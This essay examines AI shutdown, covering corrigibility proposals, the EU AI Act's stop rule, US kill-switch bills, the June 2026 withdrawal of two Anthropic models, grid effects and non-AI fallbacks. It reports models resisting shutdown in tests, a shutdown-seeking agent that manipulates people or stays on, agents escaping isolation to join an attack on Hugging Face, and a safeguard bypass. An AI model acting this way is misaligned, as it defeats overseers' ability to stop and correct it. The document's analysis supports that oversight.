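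Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts it shows that shutdown is as difficult as some people fear. A dog that would rather eat something it found may still drop it when its owner asks. A system could similarly prefer to continue in general but prefer to stop when told to, or it could object to tampering with the button, a preference that Thornley's assumptions exclude. In tests, several leading AI models have sometimes resisted shutdown, but Thorstad considers this evidence too limited to show that models would do so when a catastrophe was at stake. Thorstad also warns that the proposed remedies make systems perform worse, so developers need to know how common the problem is before deciding how much performance to give up.

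### Absolute priority for shutdown

Benavoli and colleagues propose a preference like the dog's, in which obeying a person's instruction to shut down or stay on takes absolute priority over the task. If complying were instead worth a fixed 1,000 points, a task worth 1,001 would outweigh it. The system therefore compares its options first by whether they comply and uses the value of the task only to break ties, just as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second.

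Absolute rules are often a bad idea. A robot that followed "do not kill" literally could never drive a car, because every trip carries some risk of a fatal accident. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because its meaning is relatively clear and designers can prepare for its consequences. For example, a qualified pilot can take over when an aircraft's autopilot stops. Without such a person, the surrounding infrastructure has to bring the system to a safe state.

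This condition is hard to meet. When the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447, none of the three qualified pilots on board recovered the aircraft. A system that gives shutdown absolute priority will comply with a harmful stop, worth −25, as readily as with a harmless one, worth 0. That is the right behaviour for a system whose own judgement may be faulty, but protection against harmful stops then has to come from somewhere else. The person also needs accurate information to know when to order a stop, and a rule that the system must comply does not provide it. Benavoli and colleagues have yet to work out how to build this priority ranking into a real system.

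### Systems whose main goal is to be shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a stranger proposal to give a system the primary goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. The system would do the work while it was too weak to reach its own off switch. If it became capable enough to be dangerous, it could reach the switch and would turn itself off.

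Conitzer proposes putting the system inside two barriers, with the outer one as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that a system with any worrying ability can get through it and reach a simple shutdown button. For example, developers who fear that a system might gain open access to the internet could set up a public web page that shuts it down as soon as it visits. If they fear that it could manipulate people, they could guard the button with puzzles about human psychology that are easier than manipulating anyone.

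Conitzer gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous system, and is frank about how strong its assumptions are:

- Every dangerous set of abilities lies above a weaker set that is enough to reach the button.
- Developers test a system with abilities in between before they build the dangerous one.
- That system presses the button at once.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

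Competition makes the last assumption especially doubtful, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off has a strong incentive to strengthen the inner barrier and try again.

A system that wanted to be shut down might also pursue that goal in harmful ways. Soares and colleagues worried that it would manipulate people or do damage until somebody pressed the button. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, argue that this problem is not so serious. A system could also learn the wrong goal in training. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that comes to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake, and so stays on to keep taking them.

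Conitzer also considers what would happen if a powerful system failed to reach its button for years, people came to depend on it, and it then succeeded. Going back to an older system might not help, because a widely publicized discovery that enabled the first system to reach its button could enable the older one to do the same. Conitzer suggests using puzzles that a system either solves immediately or never solves, so that any shutdown happens before people rely on it. If that fails, the system could shut down at any time, even in the middle of an operation, so a hospital using it would need a replacement ready at all times.

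## Who may order an AI system stopped, and what happens to those who rely on it

A hospital can lose an AI system that is working properly because a government can order the provider to switch it off. In June 2026, a US government directive led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models for all users, reportedly with 90 minutes to do so. The government used export controls because the United States had no law written for stopping AI systems. The European Union has such a law, but it leaves much unspecified.

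### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's stop-button rule, Article 14(4)(e), covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. When someone uses the button, the system must "come to a halt in a safe state". This requirement makes the Act better than many later proposals, which deal only with whether the system stops.

The Act does not define a safe state. Perez says the Act and similar rules also rarely specify in enough detail who may stop the system, when they may do so, what to do if the system evades the stop, and who is accountable if nobody acts in time.

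Suppose a hospital uses AI to assign patients to beds. When someone stops the software, it could leave its last plan in force or show no plan. Keeping the last plan is dangerous if it is out of date, and showing no plan is dangerous if no one on duty remembers how to assign beds by phone. The provider has a duty to design the stop but can't tell which option is safer without knowing the hospital's staffing.

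Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives access to the stop button only to the people whom the organization using the system has assigned to oversee it. A patient who notices a mistake, for example, has no right to press the button. Regulators have separate powers under the Act to take a dangerous system off the market.

When the EU passed the Act in 2024, it set 2 August 2026 as the date these duties would start to apply to sensitive uses such as hiring and lending. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover.

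### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez examined 40 laws and other instruments for governing AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping an AI system. None fully specified how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may run again.

Perez also studied about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI and analyzed 1,213 of them. In roughly 80% of these, or about 970 cases, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, Perez examined whether the legal authority or the technical means to stop the system was missing. It was mostly the authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents.

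If a chatbot gives out false medical advice, its provider can take it offline within minutes, but the person who spots the problem usually has no power to make the provider act. If an agent has copied itself to a second computer, its owner has full authority to stop it but may have no way to reach the copy. A law that creates a new power to order AI systems stopped may therefore help more with the chatbot than with the agent.

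The 80% figure probably makes people look worse at stopping AI than they are. Incident collections consist of cases that did harm and were noticed, and an agent that its owner stops in time is rarely reported. Some harms are also over before anyone could intervene, as when a model produces a single defamatory image.

Perez fixed the classification rules in advance, so Perez could not adjust the categories to suit the results. Two language models from different companies then classified the incidents independently. But two models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who had investigated the cases. It is also hard to judge from a news report whether someone could have stopped a system. The contrast between kinds of harm is therefore more useful than the exact percentage.

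### American proposals

In 2024, California's legislature passed *SB 1047*, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). This meant ending a model's training and halting every copy the developer controlled, but not copies held by others. The bill would also have required yearly independent audits of these models and barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

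Under one clause of SB 1047, a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, developers shutting down a model would have had to take into account, "as appropriate", the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The clause did not require them to find out in advance which infrastructure used the model, and they could hardly do this during an emergency.

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing. The bill would require these companies to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down.

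The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include some conduct that has not yet harmed anyone, such as sabotaging an instruction to shut down or hiding an action from a monitoring system.

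The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, so an incident that prompted it might not have qualified. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when about 1,200 of them, which were meant to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate. They reached the open internet, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. But the bill defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place in a controlled environment, so lawyers could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped.

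The bill contains some of the right ideas about safe stopping but doesn't make them firm duties. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether companies should be able to move operations that depend on a model to a backup or an earlier version. An emergency order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to notify users of the order and its effects "to the extent practicable", and preserve the model and its data for investigators. The bill doesn't specify when the service may restart.

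A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider the order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. This arrangement is sensible for the company and the government, but it gives no role to the hospitals and businesses that depend on the model.

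Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave control of the kill switch with AI companies. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reports that Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill through the Senate on 16 September 2026 and that Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. In his reported remarks, Kennedy called for a switch but did not mention a safe state. The day before Kennedy's attempt, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators did not expect this bill or two other AI bills to advance.

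Two days after Paul's objection, Newsom signed an executive order that revived the idea he had vetoed, but it required only a study. Experts had until 16 November to assess whether an emergency shutdown for the most advanced models was feasible and would work, with continuing independent checks, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

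The resulting recommendations are more careful about the effects of a stop than the bills are. State officials could order an immediate halt on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The state's Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order. *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* (in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan) adds that a complete shutdown would be a last resort, and that developers would have to work with the companies that run their servers to plan and regularly test containment.

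| Proposal | Who could order the stop | What it provides about stopping safely | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | The developer | Take disruption to infrastructure into account | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Secretary of Homeland Security | Consider backups and infrastructure when writing the rules | Introduced in July 2026, not law |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Nothing in Kennedy's reported remarks | Blocked from a fast-track vote in September 2026 |
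| California's recommendations | State officials, if the developer fails to act | Use the least restrictive measure, and lift the order when the danger passes | Need new legislation |

California's legislators can propose bills from 7 December, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Members of Congress have outlined a SAFE AI Act, which would create a federal power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger, according to Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026). In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists a "power to stop" among the gaps in the rules on AI.

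### Two models withdrawn in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, with added filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, under a programme run with the government.

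Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no way to sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez, citing an Axios headline, says the order came with 90 minutes' notice.

The government pointed to a demonstrated method of bypassing the safeguards but did not disclose a specific national-security finding. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

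Service returned in stages. The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos 5 in late June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method. Perez points out that existing rules on stopping AI barely cover this kind of staged return based on evidence.

The directive applied to foreigners, but Americans lost access to the models too because Anthropic's software could not tell the two groups apart. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, which would allow narrower stops in many cases. It would not have solved this one, because a company can't sort accounts by nationality if it has never asked users for theirs. Officials who write such orders should first find out which distinctions the company can make.

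The episode was also a mild test of what happens when a popular model becomes unavailable. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organizations can have built essential work around it. The directive did not cover Anthropic's older models, so customers could go back to those or use a competitor's. Customers would find it much harder to cope if a stop covered every model from a large provider they had depended on for years.

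### When many services lose the same model

An organization that worries about losing its AI provider can sign a contract with a second one. This works if the first provider suspends only that organization's account, but it may fail if the provider stops serving everyone.

Suppose three providers handle 40%, 35% and 25% of a country's AI work, and each could take on a fifth more than it does now. If the largest stops, the other two can absorb 12 percentage points of its 40 (a fifth of 35 is 7, and a fifth of 25 is 5). No provider can take the remaining 28, even if every customer has a valid contract with a backup. In the first minutes, all of the stopped provider's customers may try to switch at once and slow the service for the other providers' existing customers. A fallback that works for one user can fail when everybody needs it together, as happened with Waymo's taxis in the San Francisco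 blackout.

Customers may also not know that they depend on the model. A clinic might buy appointment software that uses a translation service, which uses the model. The clinic and the model's developer don't know about each other, so a notice to the developer's direct customers would not reach the clinic.

The effects of stopping an AI system can last much longer than the stop itself. Suppose an insurer uses AI to process all of the 10,000 claims it receives each day. If the AI is unavailable for 19 days and staff can process only 1,000 claims a day by hand, 171,000 claims pile up. If the AI can then process 12,000 claims a day while 10,000 new ones arrive, clearing the backlog takes another 86 days. Delays for claimants, such as people waiting for money to repair a flooded house, would continue for about three and a half months after the AI was stopped.

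Cyber-defenders are in a particularly bad position when a model is withdrawn, because attackers may keep their own tools. The June withdrawal took Mythos 5 away from the defenders and infrastructure providers Anthropic had chosen to give it to. Marlin, a critic of the AI Kill Switch Act, told Computer Weekly that an American order can't reach criminals who run freely available models on their own computers. If a provider must withdraw a model like Mythos 5 because strangers are misusing it, the order could let approved defenders keep using it under supervision. If the model itself is evading control, the defenders will have to lose it too, so they need other tools that already work.

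### Cutting the electricity

In the United States, neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut the power quickly to stop an AI system that ignores its operators, according to *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026). If a company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. They would also have to work out which data centres the system was using. Cutting grid power might still not stop the system, because data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events when they lost their connection to the grid.

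Losing a large data centre can also disturb the grid. Generators have to match demand from moment to moment, so when a large amount of demand disappears, the frequency and voltage of the supply rise. If either rises too far, it can damage equipment or cause generators to disconnect automatically.

On 10 July 2024, a fault on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia caused a series of brief voltage dips. Protective equipment in many nearby data centres responded by switching them to backup power, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand left the grid almost at once, according to the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. That is more power than a typical large nuclear reactor produces. Operators had to bring the voltage back down, and staff had to reconnect some of the data centres by hand. Grid operators have long prepared for the sudden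 loss of a power station, but they have prepared much less for losing this much demand at once.

An official who disconnects a data centre to stop an AI system could therefore disturb the grid while the system keeps running on diesel. Disconnection makes sense as a way of stopping AI only if someone on the site can also shut off the backup supply.

Stopping the software avoids the problem with backup power, but it can still cut electricity demand suddenly. Suppose a data centre uses 1,000 megawatts at full load and 300 when its chips are idle. If it halted all its work in 35 seconds, the time OpenAI reports for its research systems, demand would fall by 20 megawatts a second. Spreading the fall over ten minutes would slow it to 70 megawatts a minute and give generators time to adjust. If the AI is too dangerous to leave on for ten minutes, the operator could stop it immediately and run harmless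 calculations on the chips while gradually reducing demand.

### The case for a fast mandatory stop

Companies have a reason to shut down their AI systems too late, because a provider that suspends its model loses income right away, while the harm from leaving it on may fall on strangers. Lieu and Moran's bill responds to this by requiring the most powerful systems to have a means of shutdown and by letting the government order its use (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026). Perez's finding that agents mostly lacked a technical means of being stopped supports requiring one, since officials can't usefully order a shutdown if the system has no way to carry it out.

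A dedicated legal power to stop AI systems would also be better than an improvised one. The government was able to act in June without a dedicated law, using export controls that were not designed for the purpose. With such a law, the company would at least have known what evidence the government needed and how to challenge its decision.

A penalty has to be large relative to a company's revenue to change its decision. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. A company with $500 million in annual AI revenue, the smallest the bill covers, takes in about $1.4 million a day, so it would obey. One with $50 billion takes in $137 million a day and might prefer to pay if money were the only consideration. The government could also seek a court order, which such a company would find harder to ignore. A penalty set as a share of revenue would work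 for companies of either size.

### The case against

Somebody has to notice the danger before anyone can use a kill switch. Marlin calls detection "the real bottleneck", and the attack on Hugging Face supports this. Hugging Face's security team stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, an official with the power to order a shutdown would not have known which company to give the order to.

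The AI Kill Switch Act gives companies 15 days to report an incident. California's experts recommend 48 hours, or 24 for an imminent catastrophe, which fits an emergency power much better. A shutdown doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as installing a hidden way back into someone's network.

The most serious objection to fast stops is the risk of false alarms. Marlin notes that nobody has settled what happens when a false alarm shuts down a critical system. Officials who order a stop within minutes have little time to check the evidence, and an appeal that takes days comes too late for patients who needed the system that afternoon. Officials may also face more blame for failing to prevent a catastrophe than for a disruption that slightly affects each of millions of users, which would make them too quick to order a stop.

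Attackers could also forge a stop order to every large AI company, which could cause more disruption than attacking the companies' customers one at a time. A company that receives an order should therefore confirm it through a second channel agreed in advance, which can be done in a few minutes.

The legal commentary *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) objects that lawmakers have not made clear who would use these switches, what they would shut off, or when using them would be justified. This is a good reason to write better laws, but not to go without them, since the June directive left the same questions open.

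On balance, there is a strong case for requiring companies to build and test a fast stop, but a weaker one for letting officials use it on a whole service at short notice, unless the model is evading control or people are about to die. Most of the objections concern how officials would use the stop, so lawmakers could answer many of them by putting conditions on stop orders.

### Restricting a service in steps

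The AI Kill Switch Act and California's recommendations both allow for measures short of a shutdown. The table arranges some of them by how much they take away from ordinary users.

| Step | What ordinary users lose | When it may be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend particular accounts | Nothing, unless the provider picks the wrong accounts | A few known users are misusing the model |
| Turn off one ability, such as finding flaws in software | That ability, including for defenders | The danger comes from one kind of task |
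| Limit how fast the model works | Speed, so automated jobs start to queue | Investigators need time, and the harm depends on volume |
| Return to an earlier version | Some quality, and features that need the new version | The fault is new |
| Stop the whole service | Everything | The model is evading control, or nobody knows what is wrong |

The June withdrawal went straight to the last step for both models and ended with a better filter. Anthropic could not have trained that filter within 90 minutes, but it could perhaps have sent a much wider range of cybersecurity requests to the weaker model as a stopgap. That would have blocked some legitimate questions while everyone else kept the service.

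If a model were trying to escape, going through the steps in order would be a mistake, because each partial restriction would give it warning and time to respond. A provider should decide in advance which signs justify going straight to a full stop.

### Notice

Ninety minutes is enough time to save a document and tell colleagues, but not to call in extra nurses. The order that grounded the Boeing 737 MAX let aircraft already in the air land as planned, and the AI Kill Switch Act could include a similar rule for work already under way. Under such a rule, a provider could refuse new sessions but keep a model available for another two hours to a surgical team already using it.

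If the people causing the harm receive advance notice of a shutdown, they may use the time to copy data or finish an attack. Providers could avoid much of this risk by giving notice only to services where an interruption would endanger life. They would need a list of these services before the emergency, including ones that use the model through another company's software. Customers could register themselves, since they know best what they use the model for.

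### Substitutes that do not use AI

A second AI provider is a poor substitute if both companies rent the same data centres or one order covers them both. An earlier version of the stopped model may have the same fault. Perez proposes fallbacks that are independent of AI, so that a service can continue when every model is unavailable.

These fallbacks rarely need to do everything the AI did. The insurer that can process 1,000 of its 10,000 daily claims by hand could start with people who have lost their homes and let claims for scratched cars wait. If 8% of claims are urgent, the staff can handle all 800 each day. They need a way to identify urgent claims without the AI, such as a box on the form, and access to the policy records when the AI is down.

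Bureau of AI, a company that publishes advice for risk managers, recommends recording how to disable each important system, who can do it, how long it takes and what stops working as a result. It suggests a discussion exercise followed by a live drill. For its drill, the insurer could process claims by hand for one day every few months. If staff managed only 600 that day, the insurer would know its plan left 200 urgent claims undone and could hire or train people before a real stop.

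### Conditions for a restart

A stop order with no terms for restarting can keep a service off long after the danger has passed, because no official wants to be blamed for turning it back on. Lawmakers could make each order expire after, say, 14 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The Environmental Protection Agency's emergency orders under the Clean Air Act already have a similar limit of 60 days. But an order could expire while a model was still dangerous, so the government would have to start preparing its evidence on the first day.

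The order should also state specifically what the company must do before the order is lifted, such as show that the new filter blocks the demonstrated method and let an independent laboratory test it. A company can meet that condition in weeks, and it is close to what happened in June, whereas no company can prove that its model is safe. The company's engineers then know what to build, and its customers can estimate how long they will need their substitutes.

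When the service returns, the provider should readmit customers in groups. Customers will all want to clear their backlogs at once, and agents that were waiting may resume jobs that people have since finished by hand. Hospitals and emergency services could go first, at a limited rate, while the provider watches for the original fault. If the fault reappears, the provider can stop the service again before the remaining customers have shut down their substitutes.
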